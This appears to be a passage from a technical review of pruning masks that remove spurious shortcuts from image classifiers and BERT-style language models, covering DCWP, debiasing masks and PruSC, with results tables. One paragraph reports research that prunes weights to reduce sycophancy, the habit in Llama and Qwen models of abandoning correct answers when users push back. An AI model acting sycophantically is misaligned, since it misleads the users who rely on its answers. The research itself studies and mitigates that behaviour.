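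Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score has magnitude 1 − p_y, so a hard image with p_y = 0.1 has nine times the gradient of an easy one with p_y = 0.9. GCE with q = 0.7 multiplies the hard image's gradient by 0.20 and the easy image's by 0.93, which leaves the hard image's only about twice as large. A hard image with p_y = 0.01 has less than half the gradient of the easy one. Early in training, the shortcut makes the bias-aligned images easy, and from then on GCE helps preserve the network's reliance on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) compared the two losses for briefly trained biased networks and got better debiasing with GCE.

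GCE slows the memorising of hard images but does not stop it. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this with average precision, which is 100% when a miner ranks every bias-conflicting image above every bias-aligned one. On coloured digits with a 98% correlation, an ordinary network reached 27.0% and a GCE network 37.0%. Averaging the GCE network's scores over all passes through the data, instead of using only the last, raised its average precision to 89.3%, because bias-conflicting images are easier to distinguish early in training than later.

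The full method reached 98.8%. It trains two biased networks, which learn from an image only if both are confident about it. If only one is confident, it may have memorised the image, so a reversed gradient step makes that network unlearn it. On CelebA the full method reached 67.6%, against 27.8% for GCE alone, so mining is much harder on photographs of faces than on digits.

Park and colleagues use GCE mining for the coloured digits and both face datasets. On the digits they use only 2,000 training iterations, which probably limits memorising. For Corrupted CIFAR-10 they use the miner that averages over passes. Le and colleagues object that a network with about 99% training accuracy makes too few errors to mine, so anyone who has only the finished network must train another or recover earlier checkpoints.

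### Training the mask and the weights

After mining the counterexamples, DCWP trains the main network on the biased data for 10,000 iterations and freezes it. It then trains a mask for 2,000 iterations. Every score starts at 1.5, which corresponds to a keep-probability of about 0.8. The objective has three parts: cross-entropy with extra weight on the mined images, an alignment loss, and the penalty on the absolute values of the scores.

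Mined counterexamples are upweighted by a factor of 80. In the coloured-digit set with 1% counterexamples, 491 images break the shortcut and 54,509 follow it. If the mining were perfect, repeating each counterexample 80 times would raise their share of the data from 0.9% to 42%. With ten colours and no correlation between colour and digit, 90% of the images would break the shortcut. The printed formula instead averages the loss within each set before applying the factor, which would give the mined images 99% of the weight. Park and colleagues write that they implement the factor by oversampling, which seems to fit the 42% calculation better.

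Repeating a few images many times can make a network memorise them. Zhao and colleagues show this for ordinary training on coloured digits with a 98% correlation. Even when the true bias-conflicting images were upweighted, unbiased accuracy peaked at 87.9% and fell to 79.2% by the last pass. Park and colleagues argue that mask training avoids this because it draws a new random mask at every iteration and the sparsity penalty limits what the network can store. That is plausible for mask training, but the argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights themselves on the same oversampled images.

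The alignment loss acts on the network's representations, the lists of numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each image. Park and colleagues scale each representation z to length 1, so that the product zᵢ · zⱼ measures how similar two images look to the network. For an image i, the loss is the average over partner images j with the same label of

−log( exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) )

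where τ is a temperature and a runs over the other images in the same set as i. The loss falls when i moves closer to its partners and further from the images in the sum. DCWP applies it twice. First, i is a mined image and its partners come from the whole training set, which draws a waterbird on land towards waterbirds in general. Second, i is a bias-aligned image and its partners are mined ones. The sum then contains the other bias-aligned images, so this part also stops them from clustering tightly around the shortcut.

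The linear model shows why such clusters form. Park and colleagues pass its inputs through an untrained layer that preserves angles, then compare pairs with the same label. The expected similarity is (1 + D(2p − 1)²)/(D + 1) between two training inputs and 1/(D + 1) between a training input and a test input. With D = 3 spurious features and p = 0.95, these values are 0.86 and 0.25. Keeping only the weights on the invariant feature would give all inputs with the same label the same representation.

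After mask training, DCWP keeps every weight whose score is above zero and fine-tunes these weights with the same two losses. For the coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the factor applied to mined images during fine-tuning ranges from 10 to 80, depending on the share of counterexamples, so the reported settings were chosen with some knowledge of how strong the correlation was.

### Accuracy on the benchmarks

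Park and colleagues tested DCWP on coloured digits, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ. BFFHQ is a set of portraits labelled young or old, with gender as the shortcut. It has 19,104 training images of young women and old men, and only 96 of old women and young men. The table shows unbiased accuracy for the first two datasets and accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ, averaged over four runs. DisEnt is the method from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, and EnD uses a bias label for every training image.

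| Dataset | Counterexamples | Standard training | MRM | DisEnt | EnD (bias labels) | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | 62.36 | 60.98 | 86.74 | 84.32 | 93.41 |
| Coloured MNIST | 1% | 81.73 | 80.42 | 93.15 | 94.98 | 95.98 |
| Coloured MNIST | 2% | 89.33 | 89.31 | 95.15 | 97.01 | 97.16 |
| Coloured MNIST | 5% | 95.22 | 95.23 | 96.76 | 98.00 | 98.02 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.02 | 23.92 | 27.86 | 23.93 | 35.90 |
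| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 28.00 | 27.77 | 34.62 | 27.61 | 41.56 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 34.63 | 33.53 | 41.95 | 36.62 | 49.01 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.66 | 47.00 | 49.15 | 43.67 | 56.17 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 52.25 | 54.75 | 55.50 | 59.80 | 60.35 |

DCWP has the highest accuracy in every row. Its gain is largest where counterexamples are rarest. When 249 of the 55,000 coloured digits are counterexamples, its accuracy is 31 points above standard training, while MRM's is slightly below standard training. MRM also trains a mask on the same biased images, so masking alone can't account for the improvement. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, DCWP gains 10 to 15 points but still misclassifies most test images in every setting except the mildest.

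On CelebA, DCWP raised worst-group accuracy from 47.02% to 79.30%, while average accuracy fell from 97.80% to 94.50%. Its worst-group accuracy is close to that of *Just Train Twice*. Park and colleagues measured 76.80% for that method, but *Just Train Twice* reports 81.1% after tuning on validation images with group labels. Park and colleagues took their data split from another paper, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Le and colleagues later reran DCWP and got 73.2% on CelebA and 66.4% on Waterbirds, where standard training reached 74.9%.

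### How much of the gain comes from the mask

DCWP makes several changes at once, which Park and colleagues separate in an ablation on coloured digits with 1% counterexamples. The baseline is low because they used a simpler optimiser for this ablation.

| Mask | Extra weight on mined images | Alignment loss | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 43.10 |
| yes | for the mask only | no | 50.29 |
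| no | yes | no | 73.20 |
| no | yes | yes | 79.28 |
| yes | yes | no | 84.79 |
| yes | yes | yes | 87.96 |

Fine-tuning the whole network with the two new losses and no mask provides 36.2 of the 44.9 points gained, and adding the mask provides the other 8.7. On CelebA, the unpruned version reached 67.85% in the worst group, so the new losses account for 20.8 points and the mask for 11.5. Pruning clearly helps in both cases, but most of the gain comes from finding the counterexamples and weighting them.

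Zhao and colleagues achieve a large gain from mined counterexamples without using a mask. They rescale each training batch so that the mined images and the rest contribute equally to the gradient. On one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 99% correlation, this raised unbiased accuracy from 20.6% to 50.0%, a gain of 29 points, compared with 14 for DCWP at the same strength of correlation. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Zhao and colleagues report accuracy from the best pass through the data, which makes their result look better.

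A comparison with GraSP, a standard pruning method that picks its weights before training, suggests that making the network smaller doesn't by itself explain DCWP's improvement. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% counterexamples, the full network scored 45.66%. GraSP scored 44.21% after removing 90% of the weights, and DCWP scored 60.24% after removing 90.4%. On ordinary CIFAR-10, where there is no shortcut to remove, DCWP removed 92.4% of the weights and lowered the score by less than half a point. The comparison with GraSP isn't decisive, because DCWP also had the mined images and the new losses. A random mask of the same size, fine-tuned in the same way, would isolate the value of choosing the right weights.

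The accuracies in the ablation were all measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show how the mask alone affects a frozen network. For that, Park and colleagues provide a t-SNE plot, which draws representations as points on a plane, for coloured digits with 0.5% counterexamples. The points grouped by colour before pruning and by digit afterwards, with every surviving weight still at its trained value. This suggests that the biased network already carried usable information about shape, but a t-SNE plot can exaggerate how well groups separate, and an accuracy figure for the same pruned network would have been stronger evidence.

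### Less precise mining

For Corrupted CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues also tested a cruder miner, replacing their specialised one with an ordinary network stopped early, as in *Just Train Twice*. With 1% counterexamples, precision (the share of mined images that are bias-conflicting) fell from 86% to 20%. Recall (the share of bias-conflicting images that the miner finds) rose slightly.

| Dataset | Miner | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on bias-conflicting images | Unbiased accuracy |
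|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | averaged over passes | 85.97 | 74.89 | 35.99 | 41.56 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | early stopping | 19.71 | 79.53 | 29.75 | 36.21 |
| BFFHQ | GCE | 30.61 | 31.25 | 60.35 | 79.60 |
| BFFHQ | early stopping | 20.18 | 28.39 | 56.90 | 78.20 |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased accuracy fell from 41.56% to 36.21%. That is still above DisEnt's 34.62% and keeps about 60% of the gain over standard training, which reached 28.00%. A rough calculation suggests the loss wasn't greater because bias-conflicting images still carry far more weight than they would without mining, despite the crude miner's false picks. The training set has 442 bias-conflicting images. The precise miner picks about 385 images, about 330 of them correctly, while the crude miner picks about 1,780, about 350 of them correctly. If each picked image counts 80 times, bias-conflicting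 images make up roughly 35% of the weighted data with the precise miner and 15% with the crude one, compared with 1% without mining.

Mining worked poorly on BFFHQ even with GCE. Its precision and recall imply that it picked about 98 images, of which 30 were among the 96 real counterexamples. With the picked images, accuracy on bias-conflicting portraits was 60.35%, eight points higher than with standard training. With the cruder miner, it was 56.90%, only 0.4 points above the 56.50% that Park and colleagues measured for Nam and colleagues' method, which uses no mask.

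## Masks over language models that rely on word overlap and negation

Park and colleagues measured accuracy only after fine-tuning the weights their mask kept. In 2022, two groups reported how masks affect language models when the remaining weights keep their trained values. Most of their experiments used BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights and is tiny by 2026 standards. BERT-base is trained first on general text and then on examples of a particular task.

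### Shortcuts in pairs of sentences

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs, and a model can learn at least two shortcuts from them. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words tend to be entailed, and hypotheses with a negation word tend to be contradictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the contradiction label.

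A trained model may not use every correlation in its data. To test which ones it uses, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit sentences to remove a surface pattern without changing the relation between them, then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. The edits confirmed that both word overlap and negation were shortcuts, although RoBERTa did not use the contradiction cues that BERT used.

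HANS is a test set for checking whether a model relies on word overlap to predict entailment. The two sentences in each of its 30,000 pairs share most of their words, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match scores 50%.

PAWS tests whether paraphrase models rely on word overlap. The models are trained on QQP, a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, in which pairs that share many words are usually duplicates. PAWS includes pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?", which use the same words but have different meanings.

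The third task, FEVER, is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. The wording of some claims predicts the answer, so a model can do well without reading the evidence. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023) explains that FEVER Symmetric removes this cue by pairing each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence.

### Debiasing masks

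In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) fine-tune BERT-base on a task, freeze it and search for a mask over its individual weights. They train the mask with movement pruning, an existing method for shrinking language models. It too trains a score for every weight, but it compares the scores with a threshold, without random draws.

The original method trains the weights alongside the scores and drops the weights that move towards zero. When the weights are frozen, the scores still reflect the direction training would have moved them, because the gradient on a score again depends on the slope of the loss times the weight. The score falls if training would move the weight towards zero and rises if training would move it away.

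The pressure against shortcuts comes from the loss. A second, deliberately weak model reads each training example and gives the correct label a probability β. Meissner and colleagues use a focal loss, which reweights examples by how easy they are for the weak model. Liu and colleagues write this kind of reweighting as

loss = (1 − β) × cross-entropy

An example that the weak model gets right with β = 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, while one with β = 0.1 keeps 90%. DCWP sorted images into two sets, mined and not mined, whereas this method gives each example its own weight. Neither method needs bias labels.

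Meissner and colleagues try two kinds of weak model. The undertrained one is a full BERT trained on only 2,000 examples from MNLI, or 500 from FEVER. The underparameterised one, BERT-Tiny, is trained on all the data but has only two layers. They assume that anything a model can learn from so little data, or with so little capacity, is a shortcut. This is a guess based on how easy a feature is to learn, so the method will sometimes penalise simple features that are legitimate.

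The table compares these masks with BERTs retrained from scratch with the same kind of loss. "Negation" is accuracy on MNLI pairs that are entailments despite a negation word in the hypothesis. "PAWS, different" covers only non-duplicate pairs.

| Version of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | Negation | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS | PAWS, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 | 85.67 | 64.08 | 92.07 | 44.28 | 23.37 |
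| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 | 84.71 | 63.26 | 90.91 | 37.61 | 16.38 |
| Retrained, undertrained weak model | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 | 86.54 | 65.06 | – | – | – |
| Retrained, BERT-Tiny | 83.03 | 67.75 | 72.36 | 85.70 | 65.79 | 88.79 | 43.50 | 27.16 |
| Mask, undertrained weak model | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 | 84.55 | 64.85 | – | – | – |
| Mask, BERT-Tiny | 82.24 | 67.86 | 73.95 | 84.96 | 63.37 | 89.61 | 44.34 | 28.56 |
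| Mask, hypothesis-only model | 82.87 | 64.26 | 79.03 | – | – | – | – | – |

On HANS, the best mask gains 6.7 points over standard fine-tuning, 2.2 from pruning with the ordinary loss and 4.5 from the debiasing loss. It loses 2.5 points on MNLI. The best mask also scores higher on HANS than the best retrained network, 68.69% to 67.75%, but that lead is too small to mean much. The safer reading is that a mask over frozen weights does about as well as retraining. Meissner and colleagues ran five random seeds but do not report the spread across them, and HANS scores can vary widely between seeds. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) cites earlier findings that BERTs fine-tuned from different seeds score alike on ordinary test data and very differently on HANS.

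The PAWS result is weaker than it looks. The BERT-Tiny mask raises accuracy on non-duplicates by five points but hardly changes the overall PAWS score. If these scores are accuracies and 28.2% of the pairs are duplicates, as in the split Liu and colleagues use, accuracy on duplicates must have dropped from about 98% to about 85%. So the mask mostly made the network less likely to answer "duplicate". The retrained network shows nearly the same gain and loss.

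On FEVER Symmetric, one mask gains 0.8 points and the other loses 0.7, and both do worse than retraining.

The masks trained with both weak models lowered accuracy on the negation pairs, probably because neither model had learned that shortcut strongly enough. Meissner and colleagues then trained a separate mask for negation, using a bias model that reads only the hypothesis and a different loss, product-of-experts. This mask raised the negation score by half a point but lost most of the gain on HANS. It also required knowing in advance that the hypothesis alone could reveal the answer.

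### Switching masks, and what the search costs

Since the weights never change, a user could keep one network with several masks, apply a mask when needed, and remove it to restore the original. A mask needs one bit per weight, or about 10.5 megabytes for the 84 million weights in BERT-base's main layers. The whole network takes about 440 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. Meissner and colleagues argue that storage and switching are advantages but measure neither. Choosing which mask to apply would be the hard part, because the overlap mask lowers performance on negation and incoming sentence pairs aren't labeled with the shortcut they will trigger.

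Finding a mask can also be slow. Meissner and colleagues needed 12 passes through the training data, which they call an important limitation. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a full BERT on MNLI in three passes with the ordinary loss and five with a debiasing loss. Their mask searches take five passes on MNLI and seven on the other two tasks, so 12 may not be necessary. They also found that a search could start from a partly fine-tuned BERT. On MNLI, starting after 20,000 steps, about 55% of the usual fine-tuning, gave results close to those from the fully fine-tuned network. However, they chose this starting point by comparing the training curves afterwards, and nobody knows the right one in advance.

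Meissner and colleagues plot where one of their masks removed weights. It pruned early layers more than late ones, and attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words, more than the feed-forward part. They suggest that shortcuts may be located there. But they note that late layers are more specific to the task, so the search would prune them less anyway to protect accuracy. Plotting the mask trained with the ordinary loss would help separate the two explanations, because if it showed the same pattern, the pattern would have little to do with shortcuts.

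### Three places to look for a subnetwork

Liu and colleagues search more widely. They look for masks at three points in BERT's training:

- In the fine-tuned network, leaving the surviving weights as they are.
- In the fine-tuned network again, but then resetting the surviving weights to their values before fine-tuning and training them on the task.
- In the pretrained network, which has never been fine-tuned on the task, without training any weights at all.

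The bias model is simpler and more targeted than a weak BERT. For inference and paraphrase, it is a linear classifier that uses only measures of word overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. For FEVER, it uses only the words of the claim. Building it doesn't require annotating individual examples, but it does require knowing what the shortcut is.

The main debiasing loss is product-of-experts. It adds the log-probabilities of the network being trained, p_m, to those of the bias model, p_b, and computes cross-entropy on the result:

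loss = −log softmax(log p_m + log p_b), taken at the correct label

Suppose that a sentence pair has heavy word overlap, so the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main network still gives each label one third. The combined prediction then equals the bias model's. If the correct label is "entailment", the loss is 0.11 and the gradient on that label's score is 0.1, so the main network learns little from the pair. If the correct label is "neutral", the loss is 3.0 and the gradient is 0.95. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient would be 0.67 in both cases. At test time, the main network makes predictions without the bias model.

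They also try the reweighting loss and a third method, confidence regularisation, which trains the network to match a teacher's predictions after softening them wherever the bias model is confident. Confidence regularisation keeps more accuracy on ordinary data but improves less on the challenge sets.

The search fixes the sparsity instead of encouraging it with a penalty. It keeps adjusting its threshold to remove the same chosen share of weights, between 20% and 90%, from every weight matrix.

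In the fine-tuned BERT-base, masks can remove up to 70% of the weights and keep 95% of the full network's performance on ordinary test data. With the product-of-experts loss they also do clearly better than the full network on the challenge sets. It makes little difference whether the network had itself been fine-tuned with the debiasing loss, so one can start from an ordinary biased BERT. Liu and colleagues give exact figures for two relatives of BERT-base, the second of them three times its size:

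| Network | Version | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | standard fine-tuning | 87.14 | 68.33 |
| RoBERTa-base | retrained with product-of-experts | 86.56 | 76.15 |
| RoBERTa-base | mask, 50% sparsity | 85.40 | 75.17 |
| BERT-large | standard fine-tuning | 86.84 | 69.44 |
| BERT-large | retrained with product-of-experts | 86.25 | 76.27 |
| BERT-large | mask, 50% sparsity | 85.47 | 75.40 |
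| BERT-large | mask, 70% sparsity | 77.54 | 60.19 |
| BERT-large | mask, sparsity raised from 50% to 70% | 84.83 | 70.18 |

At 50% sparsity, the masks got most of the benefit of retraining, about six or seven points on HANS, and were roughly a point behind it on both measures. At 70%, training on BERT-large failed for some seeds. Raising the sparsity gradually fixed that, but the result was barely better on HANS than the full biased network. At 90%, HANS accuracy in BERT-base was close to chance when the sparsity was fixed from the start. The benefit therefore comes from the loss rather than from making the network small, and heavy pruning reduces it.

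PAWS scores are misleading at high sparsity. Between 70% and 90% sparsity, some masks' PAWS scores rise while their QQP performance collapses. Nearly 72% of the PAWS pairs are non-duplicates, so a network that has stopped working can outscore one that relies on word overlap. Liu and colleagues accept an improvement only where performance on ordinary data holds up. They also use ordinary test data to choose the training checkpoint. At low sparsity this would have favoured early checkpoints, which generalise badly, so for fine-tuned networks they consider only checkpoints from the last 30% of training. This restriction is reasonable, but they needed results from outside the training distribution to discover that it was necessary.

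The second search resembles MRM, except that the weights return to their pretrained values instead of random ones. These subnetworks beat the full BERT on the challenge sets even when the final fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss. This is stronger evidence than MRM's results on strongly biased images that a pattern of connections can make a network less likely to rely on a shortcut. But the pattern isn't enough by itself, since fine-tuning the same subnetworks with product-of-experts clearly improves most of them.

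In the third search, a mask over the pretrained BERT performs about as well at sparsities below 50% as a full BERT fine-tuned with product-of-experts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained network already contains robust subnetworks for the task. But although the pretrained weights were never fitted to MNLI's labels, the mask was trained on all 392,702 of them, and choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is itself a way of learning a task.

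### Masks trained on the challenge data

To find out how good such subnetworks could get, Liu and colleagues add examples from outside the training distribution to the mask's training data. They add 30,000 pairs from HANS and 11,988 from PAWS. FEVER Symmetric has no training set, so they use 708 development examples copied ten times. They keep the test examples separate.

With this help, masks over the fine-tuned BERT reach nearly 100% on HANS at sparsities from 20% to 70%, with MNLI accuracy close to the full network's. Subnetworks reset to their pretrained weights and then fine-tuned with the ordinary loss still reach almost 90% at 50% sparsity. On PAWS and FEVER Symmetric, the gap narrows considerably but does not close. The best accuracy on one version of FEVER Symmetric remains low, which Liu and colleagues attribute to having only 708 examples.

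These results are upper limits, and they show that the masks Meissner and colleagues found, at 68% to 69% on HANS, were far below the best that BERT-base allows, and that the training signal limits the search. They are weaker evidence about "almost unbiased" networks in general. HANS uses the same sentence patterns for its training and test pairs, so a mask could score well by learning those patterns and still fail on new kinds of examples where word overlap is misleading.

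### Attention heads that detect repeated words

Both groups mask individual weights. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, each of which separately computes how strongly to attend to each word. If a shortcut depended on only a few heads, it would be easy to find and remove.

*Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (Joniak and Aizawa, 2022) searched for a subnetwork free of gender stereotypes. Joniak and Aizawa froze BERT-base and trained scores for square blocks of its attention weights, using a loss that separates gendered words from stereotyped ones such as "doctor" and "nurse". They expected whole heads to disappear, as happens when the same technique compresses a network. At most eight heads did with the largest blocks, and none did with the smallest, whether or not the weights were frozen. They suggest that the bias is spread over many heads. That may be right, but the test is strict, because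 a single surviving block keeps a head from counting as removed, and a head's value matrix alone contains 48 of the smallest blocks.

Bhaskar and colleagues train masks over entire heads and feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned BERT, using 12 random seeds. They train the masks only to reproduce the full network's predictions, with no debiasing loss. At 50% sparsity, the subnetworks all stay within about 3% of the full network's accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on one type of HANS pair ranges from 4.1% to 50.2%. At 70% sparsity, almost all of them follow the shortcut completely. This is a problem for the whole approach, because pruning to preserve ordinary accuracy can make a network rely more on shortcuts without any sign of it in the ordinary test score.

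Nine heads appear in all of these subnetworks. Four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences, so they seem to implement the overlap shortcut. But when Bhaskar and colleagues removed three of the nine from the full network, accuracy on pairs in which two nouns swap places, such as the doctor and the president, fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. They propose that later heads build on the overlap detectors. To detect that the doctor and the president have changed places, a network must first detect that both sentences contain both words.

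This means that removing whatever responds to a shortcut can also remove the solution. It doesn't contradict the results of Meissner or Liu and their colleagues, whose masks can cut the path from an overlap detector to the answer and leave the detector's other connections in place. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't mask single weights because such masks are flexible enough to find subnetworks that behave quite unlike the original model, which was what they wanted to learn about.

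### Larger language models

As far as is known, no one has yet trained a mask against word overlap, or any similar task shortcut, in a language model with billions of weights. The test sets are still used at that scale. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates models on both HANS and PAWS, but debiases them without a mask. De Moura Matos and colleagues have applied structured masks to text using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

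Model size is no longer much of an obstacle to learning masks. *LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) trains a Gumbel-sigmoid switch for every weight in models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, at 50% and 60% sparsity. Its masks are designed for compression, and they beat the best layer-by-layer pruning method tested by 2.59 points on average. In principle, someone could replace its loss with a debiasing loss.

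The closest attempt at removing an unwanted association is *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), which searches instead for a set of attention heads whose removal reduces gender bias. Bias is measured by how much the toxicity of a model's text varies with the group mentioned in the prompt. Testing one on-off pattern of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads takes about 13 minutes, so the search uses two small networks trained to predict a pattern's bias and fluency, which they do in a third of a millisecond. Bias fell by up to 40% across six models. The search does not use gradients through the language model, and it targets a social bias rather than a shortcut to a task's answer.

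Other methods remove parts flagged by a score, without searching for a mask. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) masks the heads that contribute most to unfair answers. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) flag the neurons that contribute most to a model's top answer, then use ten examples to choose a layer and the share of its flagged neurons to remove. On Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, from 44.90% to 49.68%. They attribute the gain to removing dataset-specific shortcuts, but a better score on the same benchmark doesn't establish that the removed neurons carried such shortcuts.

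Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come nearest to a mask over single weights in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They target a model's habit of giving up a correct answer because the user doubts it or prefers another. For each weight, they estimate how much removing it would reduce the likelihood of sycophantic answers. The estimate is the negative of the weight times the slope of the loss, the same quantity that drives a movement-pruning score. They compute it once, without training, protect weights that matter for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

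In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B this reduced sycophancy, including on new questions and new phrasings, and left general ability almost unchanged. It also made both models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection for that useful behaviour, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they reran the sycophancy selection with fresh examples. As with BERT's overlap detectors, some of the individual weights that produced the fault were also needed for useful behaviour.

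## Masks trained on clusters, without group labels

Le and colleagues designed Pruning Spurious Correlations (PruSC) for networks that make too few training errors for DCWP to use. PruSC instead uses the representations in the network's last hidden layer. Le and colleagues assume that images with the same spurious attribute lie close together there, so that a clustering algorithm can find them without group labels. PruSC trains a mask to break up these clusters, then briefly fine-tunes the weights the mask kept.

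### Clusters in the last hidden layer

To check the assumption, Le and colleagues trained a network to predict blond hair on CelebA, reaching 95% training accuracy. They then grouped the training images into clusters with k-means and measured purity, the share of images that match the most common label in their cluster. With eight clusters, purity was 97.01% for hair colour and 97.32% for gender. Purity was also slightly higher for gender with four clusters (96.48% against 95.55%) and with sixteen (97.80% against 97.00%).

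These margins are hard to interpret because hair colour and gender almost coincide in this training set, which is not the usual CelebA one. The official training set has 71,629 women without blond hair (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*), but Le and colleagues train on only 1,558. Their counts are consistent with setting aside a fifth of the official training images for testing, then dropping nearly all the non-blond women from the rest. Hair colour predicts gender correctly for 96.4% of the resulting 74,560 images, so clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would have a gender purity of 96.4%.

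The 2,660 images that break the correlation are more informative. If every cluster consists mainly of non-blond men or mainly of blond women, the two purities at k = 8 imply that about 54% of these images are in a cluster that matches their gender and 46% are in one that matches their hair colour. The clusters therefore reflect gender about as much as hair colour, the label the network was trained on. This supports the assumption, but less strongly than two purities of 97% might suggest.

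Le and colleagues also plot the representations with t-SNE. Within the non-blond class, young people and people with beards occupy separate regions, although the network was trained without labels for age or beards. For clarity, the plot leaves out anyone with more than one of the selected attributes, which probably makes the regions look more distinct than they are.

PruSC needs differences within a class to find clusters. Long training could erase them through neural collapse, in which all the representations in a class shrink towards their mean. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that it does not seem to occur within the usual number of passes through the data. So some structure should normally remain to cluster, even in a network that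 classifies almost every training image correctly.

### Hard cases and the balanced subset

PruSC uses the clusters to choose a small training set for the mask. A cluster counts as dominated by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class, and as neutral otherwise. An image is a hard case if it lies in a cluster dominated by another class. A typical hard case is a blond man clustered with non-blond men. The network may classify him correctly, but it represents him as more similar to non-blond men than to other blond people.

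The subset contains the same number p of images from each class. For a given class, PruSC first takes all the hard cases. It then fills the remaining places with images of that class drawn equally from the clusters the class dominates and the neutral clusters. The number from each cluster is

(p − number of hard cases) / (number of clusters dominated by the class + number of neutral clusters)

Drawing equally from clusters favours small ones, which may contain unusual combinations of attributes.

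Le and colleagues set p so that the subset holds about 10% of the training data, which on CelebA is roughly 7,500 images, or 3,700 per class. At k = 8, about 3% of the training images don't match their cluster's main hair colour, which gives about 2,230 hard cases if every cluster passes the 90% threshold. On the same assumption as before, about 1,450 of these would be real counterexamples. Those 1,450 alone would make up about a fifth of the subset, whereas counterexamples make up 3.6% of the full training set. PruSC therefore rebalances the data considerably before it trains any mask.

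### A loss that breaks up clusters

The mask uses the same Gumbel-sigmoid switches as DCWP. Its objective adds a contrastive loss to the usual cross-entropy and penalty on the scores.

The contrastive loss starts from a randomly chosen image, the anchor. Its positives are images with the same label from other clusters. Its negatives are images from its own cluster, whatever their label. In the notation of DCWP's alignment loss, with z for the anchor, it sums the following over all positives i:

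−log( exp(z · zᵢ / τ) / (Σₚ exp(z · zₚ / τ) + Σₙ exp(z · zₙ / τ)) )

The index p runs over the positives and n over the negatives. Suppose τ is 0.5 and an anchor has one positive, with similarity 0.2, and one negative, with similarity 0.9. The loss is then 1.62. If the mask reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss is therefore lower for masks that move a non-blond man closer to non-blond people in other clusters and away from his near neighbours, most of whom are also non-blond men. Cross-entropy keeps the class together as the mask makes these changes.

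Using negatives from the same class is unusual, but it seems to help. Restricting the negatives to images of another class lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.7% to 73.1%. Le and colleagues point out that clusters this pure contain few images of another class. Worst-group accuracy was 61.5% with the standard supervised contrastive loss, which ignores clusters and pulls all images of a class together. This loss tightens existing clusters, including those whose images share a spurious attribute.

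Le and colleagues also replaced the k-means clusters with other groupings, keeping the other settings fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6% with k-means, 84.8% with the true gender labels and a group-balanced subset, and 64.9% when images were grouped by whether an early-stopped network had misclassified them. If the clusters were only a substitute for gender labels, the true labels should have done at least as well. They suggest that clusters suit the loss better because both depend on distances between representations. A simpler possibility is that they had chosen the other settings to suit k-means.

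After mask training, PruSC fine-tunes the remaining weights on the same subset for two to five passes, using only the cross-entropy loss. The main experiments remove about half the weights. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when the mask removed 40% to 50% of the weights, and both average and worst-group accuracy dropped when it removed more than 70%.

### Worst-group accuracy and the rerun of DCWP

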